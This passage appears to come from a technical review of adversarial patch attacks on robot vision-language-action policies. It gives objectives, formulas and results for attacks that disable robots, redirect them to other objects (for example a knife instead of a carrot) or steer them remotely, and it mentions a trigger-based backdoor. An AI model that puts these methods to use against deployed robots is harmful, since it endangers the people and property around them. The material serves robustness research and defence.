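Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the features of tile $i$ without and with the patch. The weight $W_i$ runs from 1 to 3 and is highest where the encoder's attention is strongest. The second part gives the patch the features of an arm. It alternates every five steps between two targets: the embeddings of words such as "robot" and "claw", and the average features of the real arm, which a segmentation model outlines in the clean image.

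Fu and colleagues optimised the patch on OpenVLA's Spatial variant and tested it on 11 other models from three families. UniVLA produces actions through a learned intermediate code, and CronusVLA predicts continuous actions from several frames. The table gives average failure rates, including those for a plain picture of a robot arm used as a patch.

| Victims | No patch | Random patch | Picture of an arm | UADA, DoFs 1–3 | VLA-Hijack |
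|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, other three variants | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four variants | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four variants | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The paper's average failure rates, 61.6% for VLA-Hijack and 37.5% for UADA, combine these model families. UADA was already effective within the OpenVLA family. VLA-Hijack improved on it mainly on UniVLA, where the failure rate still ranged from 25% on the Goal variant to 100% on the Object variant. CronusVLA still completed most of its tasks. A VLA-Hijack patch optimised on BridgeData gave a similar average of 63.7% over all 12 models, compared with 21.0% for the best earlier attack and 16.1% for random noise.

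UniVLA is more similar to OpenVLA than its action format suggests. Both build on Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that describes images and answers questions about them but does not control robots. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker needs only this shared ancestor. Their attacker never uses a VLA policy, whether the victim or a surrogate.

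One of their objectives disrupts the image features after the projector, where they enter the language model. It combines a contrastive term like EDPA's with a second term that directly lowers the similarity between each tile's clean and patched features. The contrastive term alone does not reward a patch for lowering every similarity by the same amount, because the fraction inside the loss stays the same.

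The other objective is semantic and acts deeper in the network. Pang and colleagues use the logit lens, which applies the language model's output vocabulary to the image tiles at an intermediate layer, to score how strongly each tile encodes a given word. They then optimise the patch to lower the scores for the target object, its attributes and its position relative to other things. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 39% when they added the semantic objective only after the visual features had shifted far enough, but to 47% when they used both objectives from the start.

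Across all four suites, the combined attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8% to 33.2% and UniVLA's from 93.1% to 46.0%. Random patches reduced these rates to 49.0% and 67.6%. The optimised pattern therefore accounts for about 16 points on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA, roughly half of the total drop. The random patches were unusually harmful here, probably because they appeared at a random place in each episode and sometimes covered something important. Patches optimised on BridgeData worked about as well as those optimised on LIBERO, so the attacker does not need images of the victim's workplace.

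EDPA and UPA-RFAS did worse in this setting, leaving OpenVLA at 46.2% and 41.5%. These results don't fairly rank the original attacks, because Pang and colleagues had to run UPA-RFAS without its attention and semantic terms.

Patches made using models that OpenVLA was not built from had little or no more effect on it than random patches. LLaVA-1.5 has a Llama 2 language model, as OpenVLA does, but a different vision encoder. With its patches, OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8%, about 5 points lower than with a random patch. PaliGemma differs from OpenVLA in its language model and most of its vision system, and its patches did no better than random ones (48.7% success against 49.0%). Sharing a language model therefore seems to help a patch transfer very little unless the models also share a vision encoder.

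Attacking features does not always transfer better than attacking actions, even when the patch is optimised on the model from which the policy is derived. $\pi_{0.5}$ is derived from PaliGemma, but patches optimised on PaliGemma left its success rate at 93.6%, compared with 94.6% for a random patch. UADA patches, which attack actions, reduced it to 82.9% even though they were optimised on OpenVLA and BridgeData.

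### One encoder behind several world action models

The most complete transfer so far is between policies that share an encoder. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, attacked world action models, which combine predicting how a scene will change with choosing the robot's actions. Several of these models reuse a public vision encoder, and the attacker needs only that encoder, knowledge of how the model prepares its images, and six frames from a single task. The objective is simpler than any of those above:

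$$\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{J N_Z} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \| E(T_p(x_j)) - E(x_j) \|_1$$

$E$ is the encoder, $T_p(x_j)$ is frame $x_j$ with patch $p$ pasted in, $J$ is the number of frames and $N_Z$ is the number of values in the encoder's output. The attacker maximises the average change in those values, using an objective with no terms for words, attention or actions.

The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. It cut FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch cut it to 81.45%. A second patch cut FastWAM's success rate on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks, from 90.86% to zero, while a random patch cut it to 79.20%. Without further optimisation, the LIBERO patch reduced the success rates of two versions of another model, DreamWAM, to 1.45% and 1.00%, and the RoboTwin patch reduced that of a third model, Motus, to 10.60%. With random patches, all three stayed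 above 82%. One of the DreamWAM versions does not generate future frames when it chooses its actions, so the attack can work without corrupting them.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues traced how such a small patch has such a large effect. Inside the encoder, an attention layer lets distant parts of the image exchange information. Before this layer, less than 1% of the change in the features (measured by squared size) was outside the patch area. This share rose to 71% after the layer and 79% in the encoder's final output. With a random patch, the share stayed near 1%. When they restored the layer's clean attention weights, or the clean values those weights combine, most of the distant change disappeared.

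The change was also nearly the same in every scene. Outside the patch area, the average change over 12 moments of the original task had a median cosine similarity of 0.98 with the changes at 36 moments from other tasks, compared with 0.72 for a random patch. Six frames are enough because the patch causes almost the same change whatever the image contains. The change depends on where the patch sits, however, and moving the patch to another corner removed almost all of its effect.

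Patches made on VLA policies barely affected FastWAM. Success was 75.85% under UADA and 76.55% under UPA-RFAS, about 5 points lower than with a random patch. By contrast, UPA-RFAS nearly disabled OpenVLA-OFT, which has a different action head from the surrogate but the same encoder design and pretraining. Together with the LLaVA and PaliGemma tests, this suggests that a shared encoder predicts transfer better than a shared method of producing actions. Transfer also depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the encoder, as the weak effect of base-model patches on $\pi_0$ shows.

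### Do the patches work by looking like robot arms?

Many optimised patches look like parts of a robot. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of theirs resembled the joints of an arm, and suggested that policies become biased because they learn from few types of robot and a narrow range of camera views. Xu and colleagues proposed more specifically that vision encoders overfit to the appearance of robot arms. Robot datasets are small compared with internet datasets, and a fixed camera records the arm in every frame.

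They point out that vulnerability to EDPA follows the order this predicts. OpenVLA learned mostly from fixed cameras and was the easiest to attack. OpenVLA-OFT, which received wrist-camera images only during fine-tuning, came second. $\pi_0$ had them from pretraining onwards and was the hardest to attack, and the patches for it also looked less like an arm. But the three policies differ in many other ways, including their architecture and the rest of their training data.

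Fu and colleagues argue that the arm makes patches transfer between models. Their best evidence is a plain picture of an arm, which caused 23.5% of episodes to fail on average across all 12 models, more than any of the earlier attacks' BridgeData patches. But almost all of that effect was on OpenVLA, mainly the Spatial variant, where the failure rate reached 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for random noise. The picture's failure rate exceeded the random patch's by about 3 percentage points on UniVLA and by less than one on CronusVLA. OpenVLA seems to react to pictures of arms, but these results are poor evidence that all such policies share this weakness.

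The appearance of VLA-Hijack's own patches can't show whether imitating an arm explains their transfer, because the objective rewards them for having the features of an arm. In the ablation, removing the suppression term reduced transfer to UniVLA almost to the level of the earlier attacks, even though the patch still imitated an arm. The suppression term pushes features away from their clean values across the whole image, with extra weight wherever the encoder attends, including the target objects, so its effect is not specific to arms. Removing either injection target also weakened the attack, so imitating an arm contributes, but it does little without the general disturbance of features.

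UPA-RFAS is the clearest counterexample. Lu and colleagues report that UADA's patches closely resemble a gripper, while UPA-RFAS patches do not look like any object and transferred much better to OpenVLA-OFT. They conclude that resemblance to an arm is a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, which is nearly the opposite of Fu and colleagues' view. Both groups judged resemblance by eye. Fu and colleagues did not include UPA-RFAS in their comparison, so nobody has compared the two groups' attacks on the same policies.

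In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) optimised patches with full access to OpenVLA. The model failed every episode with a patch mounted on the robot's arm, and 75.4% of episodes with a patch made to resemble a small object in the scene. This fits the idea that the arm's appearance affects the policy's actions. But a patch on the arm also hides part of it and moves with it, and the experiment had no random patch in the same place to separate these effects.

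Pang and colleagues optimised patches on Prismatic-7B, an ancestor of OpenVLA and UniVLA that had not been trained on robot data. The patches still harmed both policies more than random ones did, which suggests that a patch can work without exploiting a policy's overfitting to robot arms. The harm was much smaller than when an attacker has the policy's own encoder, so robot training may well add another weakness. Training the same policy with and without the arm in view, then attacking both versions, would test this directly.

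## Patches against policies that refine noise into movements

The attacks described so far did much less harm to $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ than to OpenVLA. Some researchers have suggested that flow matching, which $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ use to produce actions, protects them. Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that it does not. In simulation, their patch covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image and made $\pi_0$ fail almost every task it could otherwise complete.

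### The case for resistance

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several policies under 17 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, reworded instructions, noisy motor commands and pushes on the arm. On LIBERO, $\pi_0$ had an average success rate of 62.6%, compared with 34.4% for OpenVLA. Under heavy random noise in the camera image, $\pi_0$ succeeded 51.4% of the time and OpenVLA 0.8%.

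To find out whether flow matching was responsible, they also tested $\pi_0$-FAST, which shares $\pi_0$'s vision-language model but outputs actions as tokens, as OpenVLA does. $\pi_0$ did 5.1 percentage points better. This is some evidence that flow matching helps, but $\pi_0$-FAST still beat OpenVLA by about 23 points without it, so most of $\pi_0$'s lead over OpenVLA probably comes from other differences, such as the training data. Under one disturbance, which turned 10% of the pixels black or white, $\pi_0$'s success rate fell to 20.8%, slightly below OpenVLA's 21.6%.

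None of the 17 disturbances was an optimised patch. Random disturbances test how a policy performs on typical bad input, not on the worst input an attacker could find.

Pang and colleagues did use optimised patches, and they suggest two reasons why these barely affected $\pi_{0.5}$. Training on robot data may have changed the features of PaliGemma, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ was built from, so much that a patch optimised on PaliGemma no longer works. Alternatively, the repeated refinement of the action may smooth out the patch's influence before it reaches the robot. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the attacker never had access to $\pi_{0.5}$ itself. Only smoothing would protect the policy from an attacker who has its parameters.

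### What happens to an early error

To train a flow-matching policy, developers blend a correct action $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1 - \tau)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The network sees the blend and the observation $o$, and learns to predict the velocity $A - \epsilon$, which points from the noise to the action. When the robot is running, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly applies

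$$A \leftarrow A + \Delta\tau \cdot v(A, o)$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity. With ten steps, $\Delta\tau$ is 0.1.

Suppose an action is a single number, the correct action is 1 and the noise happens to be 0.1. The correct velocity is 0.9, so each step adds 0.09 and the value reaches 1 after ten steps. Now suppose something changes the velocity in the first step only, from 0.9 to −2.1. The value moves to −0.11 instead of 0.19, an error of 0.30. The final error depends on how the network responds to this altered value in the other nine steps:

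| Later steps | After step 1 | After step 5 | After step 10 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error in step 1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The velocity stays at 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The network re-aims at 1 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The network heads for the nearer of 1 and −1 | −0.11 | −0.51 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

Smoothing works best when only one action suits the scene, because a well-trained network can steer any starting value to that action and the error disappears. But if the network has learned two plausible actions, such as opening and closing the gripper, a small early error can lead it towards the wrong one.

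A patch is also harder to correct than the error in this example, because the policy uses the same image in all ten steps. Similarly, averaging several photographs removes random grain but not a sticker that appears in all of them.

In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) had already exploited the early steps by fine-tuning a flow-matching policy so that a trigger in the scene, such as an inverted cup, would produce wrong actions. During this training, they corrupted the velocity only for $\tau$ up to 0.4 and relied on the remaining steps to amplify the error. The attacker must then supply the victim with the modified model. Tae and Lee asked whether a patch could do something similar to an unmodified model.

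They first measured how an early error develops in $\pi_0$ by showing the network a patched image in one step and the clean image in all the others. When the patched image came early, the deviation in velocity shrank at first and then grew about threefold, even though the network was seeing the clean image again. $\pi_0$ therefore partly corrects an early error but later amplifies what remains.

### How DRIFT works

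Tae and Lee's attack, DRIFT, changes the policy's velocity in the first step. The attacker makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\| v(\epsilon, o^{+}) - v(\epsilon, o) \|^2$$

where $\delta$ is the patch, $o$ is the clean observation and $o^{+}$ is the same observation with the patch pasted in. Both velocities start from the same noise, so any difference comes from the patch. The attack is untargeted, and the formula rewards a change in any direction.

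The patch measures 32 × 32 pixels and sits at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image, over the gripper. Tae and Lee optimised it on a single consumer graphics card for 500 iterations, using 696 frames from the Spatial suite and $\pi_0$'s own parameters, and then tested the same patch on all four suites. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the velocity network, whereas attacking the finished action requires backpropagating through all ten steps.

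Chen and colleagues used a similar shortcut against diffusion policies in 2024. They added noise to a correct action and optimised the attack to make the network predict that noise wrongly. They picked a refinement step at random for each update, whereas DRIFT always uses the first.

When Tae and Lee optimised separate patches for single denoising steps, patches for any of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while those for the last four did almost nothing. The late-step patches also changed the velocity much less during optimisation, so the optimiser had failed to find a strong patch. This is probably because a partly refined action already contains much of the information the network needs, so the image has less influence.

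DRIFT's objective covers only the first step, but the patch stays in view during all ten steps when the robot is running. The attack's success rate therefore doesn't show that an error in the first step is enough to make a task fail.

### Why attacking more steps made the patch weaker

Surprisingly, Tae and Lee found that a patch optimised against the first step alone was stronger than one optimised against several early steps. They define ASR as the share of the policy's normal successes that the attack removes. On $\pi_0$, ASR was 99.8% when the patch was optimised against the first step, 77.5% for the first three and 79.7% for the first five. The small rise from three to five steps means little, because results varied widely between separately optimised patches.

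Their explanation is gradient conflict. Each attacked step has a gradient that indicates how to change the patch's pixels to alter that step's velocity, and the attacker sums these gradients. The gradients of neighbouring steps mostly agree, but those of the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so part of the signal cancels out.

To test this, they used PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other. The table compares PCGrad with simply adding the gradients. The second column gives the length of the summed gradient as a fraction of the length it would have if the gradients from all the steps pointed in the same direction.

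| Steps attacked | Gradient length kept | ASR, main test | ASR, follow-up with plain addition | ASR, follow-up with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.00 | 99.8% | – | – |
| First 3 | 0.94 | 77.5% | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 0.88 | 79.7% | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | 0.45 | – | 14.9% | 30.9% |

PCGrad restored the attack completely for three and five steps, which is good evidence that gradient conflict weakens it. The conflict must act by changing the direction of the updates rather than by shortening the gradient. With three steps, the summed gradient keeps 94% of its length, and a shorter gradient would not slow the optimiser anyway, because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Even with PCGrad, the ten-step patch remained weak, so either the method can't resolve conflicts this severe or something else also weakens the patch.

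Attacking fewer steps does not always work better, either. An and colleagues needed a wide window of early steps to train their backdoor into the model. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, found that using every step helped even when the attacker left the model unchanged. They attacked $\pi_{0.5}$ with faint noise over the whole image. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, success on one LIBERO task fell by 38 percentage points if the objective covered the finished action and the velocities in all steps, but by only 17 points if it covered the finished action alone.

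Their attack recalculated the noise each time the policy planned new movements, so the noise only had to suit the current image. DRIFT has to find one pattern that works across hundreds of frames. This may be why conflict between steps weakened DRIFT so much, but nobody has compared the two objectives under the same conditions.

### Results on both policies

Without a patch, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 95.0% of episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 97.3%. The table gives the average ASR over the four suites and three separately generated patches per method, with patch sizes in pixels.

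| Patch | ASR on $\pi_0$ | ASR on $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% (32 × 32) | 6.5% (64 × 64) |
| UADA | 13.2% (32 × 32) | 30.5% (64 × 64) |
| EDPA | 25.3% (64 × 64) | 1.5% (64 × 64) |
| DRIFT | 99.8% (32 × 32) | 99.3% (64 × 64) |

Covering the gripper explains very little of DRIFT's effect, since a random patch in the same place was almost harmless. The attack also worked on suites not used in the optimisation. $\pi_{0.5}$ was somewhat harder to attack and needed a patch with four times the area.

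In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, the patch made the robot close its gripper within the first seven control steps instead of around step 46. The robot then kept moving with its gripper closed, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. The attack's objective does not include closing the gripper, but the gripper is the part of the action that most resembles a choice between two values, so an early error would be most likely to cause a wrong choice there. This may also explain how DRIFT could disable $\pi_0$ with an average action deviation of only 8.5% of the maximum, against 3.6% for the random patch.

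Tae and Lee conclude that earlier attacks failed because they ignored the refinement steps. The baselines only partly support this. The version of UADA in these tests maximises the change in the finished action, and its results on $\pi_{0.5}$ varied widely. On the Object suite, its ASR averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, about what one would expect if one of the three patches disabled the policy and the other two did nothing. Attacking the finished action can apparently break $\pi_{0.5}$, but it rarely produces a patch that does so within 500 iterations.

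Two other results also suggest this. Pan and colleagues' noise, which could change each pixel by up to 3/255, made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail almost every attempt at their main task, even with an objective that covered only the finished action. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) optimised a UADA patch on a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that used only the main camera. Success on LIBERO-Long fell from 54.4% to 46.8% when the patch appeared three times per episode and to 26.0% when it appeared ten times. They had no random patch for comparison, and this version was far less reliable than the usual two-camera model even without a patch, so the result may not apply to the two-camera model.

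The EDPA comparison is less informative. Xu and colleagues cut $\pi_0$'s successes by about 37% with EDPA, but they put a patch in each camera's view, while Tae and Lee allowed only one patch, in the wrist view. Tae and Lee also give no result for a random 64 × 64 patch on $\pi_0$, so it is unclear how much of EDPA's 25.3% came from covering more of the image.

### What remains of the claim

DRIFT shows that an attacker with access to the policy's parameters can disable $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation about as completely as they can disable OpenVLA, so refining noise into actions is not itself a defence. The earlier results still hold for the attacks tested, most of which relied on transfer.

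DRIFT transfers poorly too, even between two models from the same company. A 64 × 64 patch optimised on $\pi_0$ had an ASR of 8.9% on $\pi_{0.5}$, barely above the 6.5% for a random patch. A patch optimised on $\pi_{0.5}$ had an ASR of 24.7% on $\pi_0$. An owner who keeps a fine-tuned flow-matching policy private therefore still has some protection against the patches tested so far. Anyone who uses a publicly released model unchanged has less, because the attacker can download the same parameters.

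The attacker also needs to get a sticker onto the gripper. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a fixed patch position in its image is more realistic than it would be for a sheet on the table. But Tae and Lee pasted the patch digitally, at the same pixels during optimisation and testing. A real sticker would shift in the image as the gripper opened and closed, and its colours would change with the light. The pattern can be fairly faint, since ASR reached 97% when each pixel could differ from its starting grey by at most 10% of the full brightness range, but ASR collapsed when they halved this limit. JPEG compression of the camera image also weakened the attack. Tae and Lee estimate that the patch would be 2 to 3 cm wide, but they did not print one or test the attack on a real robot.

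## Patches that make the robot do a chosen task

DRIFT disables a robot in whatever way the optimisation finds. An attacker may instead want the robot to do something specific, such as pick up a knife when the user asked for a carrot. Researchers have demonstrated three levels of this control: forcing a fixed action, redirecting the robot to another object or task, and steering it continuously.

Controlling what a robot does is harder than making it fail. To force an action such as standing still, a patch has to produce the same output in every frame, whatever the scene contains. To redirect the robot to a different object, it has to produce a different output at each step, because the right movement depends on where the arm and that object are. A fixed pattern can't encode all these movements, so it has to change which object the policy pursues while leaving its grasping skills intact. The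 patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) doesn't do this, because its placement determines which object the robot mishandles but not what the robot does instead. Continuous steering can take a robot to places it never learned to go, and the attacker has to keep intervening while it moves.

### Forcing an action with a natural-looking patch

Han and colleagues' DURA attack, like Wang and colleagues' TMA, aims to force a fixed action, such as staying still or moving forward, but DURA's patch is also meant to look like an ordinary picture.

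DURA relies on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The attacker converts an ordinary picture into the model's compressed code, adds noise, and lets the model remove it over 200 steps. After each step, the attack shifts the code slightly:

$$z_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - s\,g_t$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is the code after the denoising step, $s$ is the step size, and $g_t$ is the direction that would move the robot's output further from the target action. The shifts make the picture adversarial, and denoising keeps it natural. Before each step, the attacker mixes in 20% of the code from an undisturbed run to keep the patch close to the original picture.

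A white-box attacker calculates $g_t$ from the policy's gradients. An attacker who can only query the policy estimates it by trial and error: they create $K$ noisy variants of the current code, turn each into a patch, and record how far the resulting actions are from the target. The estimate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mathcal{L}_k - b)\,\epsilon_k$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the noise in variant $k$, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is its loss, and $b$ is a constant that makes the estimate less erratic. Noise that led to a high loss counts as a direction to avoid.

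The table shows average failure rates on LIBERO for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, the token-based version of $\pi_0$.

| Patch | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| TMA adapted to use queries only | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

The query-only version of TMA did little more harm to OpenVLA than an ordinary picture did. Searching through a diffusion model's code therefore seems to make much better use of queries than searching through pixels.

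On OpenVLA, attack precision (the share of steps that matched the chosen action) averaged 82.0% with white-box patches and 67.3% with query-only patches, compared with 25.0% without a patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised pattern causes the freezing, not just the presence of a patch. To support this, they need the corresponding figure for the ordinary picture, which they do not give.

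They also printed a patch and showed it to a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report how many times they tried this, so the success rate is unknown. They assessed how natural the patches look using only six automatic image measures. DURA's patches came closer to the unpatched scene on these measures than patches from earlier attacks did, but it remains unknown whether a person in the room would notice one.

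### Redirecting the robot through its reasoning

Some VLA policies produce an intermediate plan before they act, which developers call reasoning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, attacked three of them:

- MolmoAct outputs a path across the image for the arm to follow.
- GraspVLA outputs a box around the object it is about to grasp, and a grasp pose.
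- InstructVLA outputs a subtask in words.

They first checked whether these plans influence the robot's movements at all, by pairing the plan for one task with the instruction for another. GraspVLA followed the plan completely, finishing the plan's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. On MolmoAct and InstructVLA, neither input clearly won. To measure this, they compared the arm's path with a normal run of each task:

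$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{plan}} - s_{\text{instruction}}}{s_{\text{plan}} + s_{\text{instruction}}}$$

where each $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Both models averaged about 0.05, which means that the path was almost equally similar to the two tasks.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a similar split in another policy, DeepThinkVLA, by editing its written reasoning. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 97.3% to 76.5% when they replaced the object names in the reasoning and left the instruction unchanged. With a wrong instruction, success was 11.5% if the policy reasoned from that instruction and 59.3% if they inserted the correct reasoning. The reasoning therefore affects the policy's actions a good deal, but the instruction still influences them when an attacker corrupts the reasoning. On the other three suites, where the scene largely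 determines the task, wrong object names lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

TRAP makes the policy output the plan for the attacker's task while the user's instruction stays the same. The attacker records the policy carrying out both tasks without a patch, then optimises a patch to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t}, \tilde{O}, I) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

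In this formula, $r^*_t$ is piece $t$ of the target plan, $\tilde{O}$ is the patched image and $I$ is the user's instruction. The second term compares the policy's actions with those recorded for the attacker's task. The attack is white-box and needs a new patch for each pair of tasks.

Huang and colleagues count a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task. In simulation, they measured these rates:

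| Patch | MolmoAct | GraspVLA | InstructVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Optimised for actions only | 9.7% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Optimised for reasoning only | 49.5% | 69.0% | 4.0% |
| TRAP (both) | 48.1% | 75.8% | 33.7% |

A robot almost never completes the attacker's task by accident when a random patch covers part of its view, so blocking the view accounts for very little of these results.

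Attacking the reasoning alone was enough on MolmoAct and GraspVLA but failed on InstructVLA. InstructVLA output the attacker's subtask, but its movements then became repetitive. Huang and colleagues found that the patch had pushed the model's internal features far from their normal range. Adding the action term kept the features closer to normal and let the robot carry out the subtask. They conclude that the link from reasoning to action is weak or unstable in InstructVLA.

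InstructVLA and MolmoAct scored almost the same on the test with mismatched plans and instructions, so those scores would not have predicted this. That test, however, used clean images. The form of the plan may explain the difference. A path or a box already shows where the arm should go, whereas "pick up the can" leaves the policy to find the can in an image that the patch has distorted. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only three models and they differ in many other ways.

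The user's wording also matters. On the task where TRAP worked best, paraphrasing the instruction barely lowered its success rate on MolmoAct, from 72.0% to 70.6%, but cut it from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA. Huang and colleagues also tried to make one patch that would impose the same task whatever the user asked for. When the instructions named objects in the scene, it succeeded 0.7% of the time on MolmoAct, 6% on GraspVLA and 25% on InstructVLA. An attacker therefore needs a fairly good idea of what the user will ask for.

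Transfer was also limited. Moving a patch from one version of MolmoAct to another reduced its success rate from 48% to 18%, and moving one between two versions of InstructVLA reduced it from 33% to 9%.

### TRAP in print

For the real-world trials, Huang and colleagues used GraspVLA on a Franka arm with two cameras. The instruction was "pick up carrot" and the attacker's target was a knife. They corrected the patch for the camera's perspective and for the colour changes caused by printing.

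With a 20 × 20 cm patch lying unobstructed on the table, the attack disrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task of picking up the knife in only 5. The patch tended to lose its effect when large arm movements changed the view, and GraspVLA sometimes drew its box around the patch instead of the knife.

In a second set of trials, the patch was a 57 × 43 cm tablecloth with objects lying on it. A cloth with directly optimised pixels succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. Another, generated with a neural network that favours smooth shapes, looked more like an ordinary picture and succeeded in 17 of 50. The difference is well within chance, so the disguise reduced the success rate little, if at all.

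It is surprising that the cloth worked at all with objects on top, because in simulation, covering 10% of a patch reduced TRAP's success on GraspVLA to 8.6% when the covered part was at the edge and to zero when it was at the centre. The cloth's larger area, about six times that of the smaller print, may have compensated for the hidden parts.

### Updating the targets as the robot moves

TRAP takes its targets from recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task without a patch. With the patch in view, the arm takes a slightly different path and soon reaches positions that are not in the recording. The recorded action for that moment may then be wrong, so a patch can match the recording closely and still fail.

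Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, address this with TRACO, a method that recalculates the targets. They posted it in October 2026. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the robot with the current patch and the user's instruction, and records the states it reaches.
2. At selected states, the attacker gives the same policy the clean image and the attacker's instruction. Its output becomes the new target.
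3. The attacker updates the patch so that the policy's output with the patch and the user's instruction moves closer to these targets.

To select the states, TRACO compares the position of the robot's hand with a successful run of the attacker's task. The last checkpoint before the two paths separate is the frontier. If $\bar{\ell}_F$ is the average error there and $\bar{\ell}_P$ the average error at earlier checkpoints, the attacker minimises

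$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{\ell}_F^{\,2} + \bar{\ell}_P^{\,2}\right)$$

The first term helps the robot get further, and the second helps it keep the progress it has made. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the larger one.

The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in object layouts not used to optimise the patches. Only InstructVLA produces written reasoning, and its patches use TRAP's objective. Patches for the other models are optimised to match actions, or the velocities that produce them.

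| Policy | How it produces actions | Recorded targets | TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | Flow matching | 54.0% | 67.2% |
| GR00T | Flow matching | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| LangForce | Flow matching | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| FAST | Tokens | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| OFT | Direct prediction | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| InstructVLA | Flow matching | 44.0% | 53.6% |

TRACO helped on four of the six policies, made no difference on LangForce and did slightly worse on OFT. When the attack used faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch, TRACO raised success on OFT from 24.0% to 79.6%, so the method can work on that policy. A small patch may have too little influence over OFT.

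The column for recorded targets also shows that an attacker can redirect policies that have no written reasoning, so removing the reasoning would take away one means of attack but would not prevent redirection. Most of these redirections were modest, though, since in four of the five LIBERO task pairs the robot still put something in the basket and only the object changed.

Ye and colleagues' results on InstructVLA also support TRAP's main finding about that model. In the layouts used for optimisation, patches with recorded targets succeeded 8.8% of the time when they attacked only the actions, 11.2% when they attacked only the reasoning, and 64.0% when they attacked both. TRACO raised the reasoning-only result to 30.4%, so outdated targets explain only part of that attack's low success rate.

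The test with printed patches used a GR00T policy on an SO-101, a small robot arm. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch instead. With a patch on the wall, TRACO succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch optimised to match recorded actions. Two equally effective patches would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that TRACO makes better printed patches.

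TRACO also requires more access than TRAP, because the attacker has to run the victim's policy while developing the patch, on average about 50 times per task in simulation.

### Steering a robot by keyboard

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (June 2026), Yin, Chai and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a robot go beyond the tasks its policy already knows. They attacked diffusion policies that had each learned one task and took no written instructions. For each policy, they optimised four patches, one each to bias the robot's movements forward, backward, left and right. A human operator watches the robot and switches between the patches with a keyboard. When the operator releases the keys, the robot returns to its normal task.

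Four operators tried to steer a robot to a target that only they could see in four tasks: pushing a block, flying a simulated delivery drone, driving through a simulated home, and driving through a real corridor. Each operator made ten attempts per task, and all 40 attempts at each task succeeded.

The patches did not have to be reliable for this to work, because the operators could see each error and correct it. In the simulated home, the patches shifted the movement in the intended direction only 66% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

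A more conventional attack trained a patch to make the policy act as it would if the goal were elsewhere. It succeeded in none of the 40 attempts on any task. When Yin and colleagues moved the goal in the block-pushing task without using a patch, the policy kept producing nearly the same actions. It had learned only one goal, so its output was useless as a target for training the patch. TRACO also uses the attacked policy's output as a target, but Ye and colleagues chose tasks that their policies could already perform when instructed.

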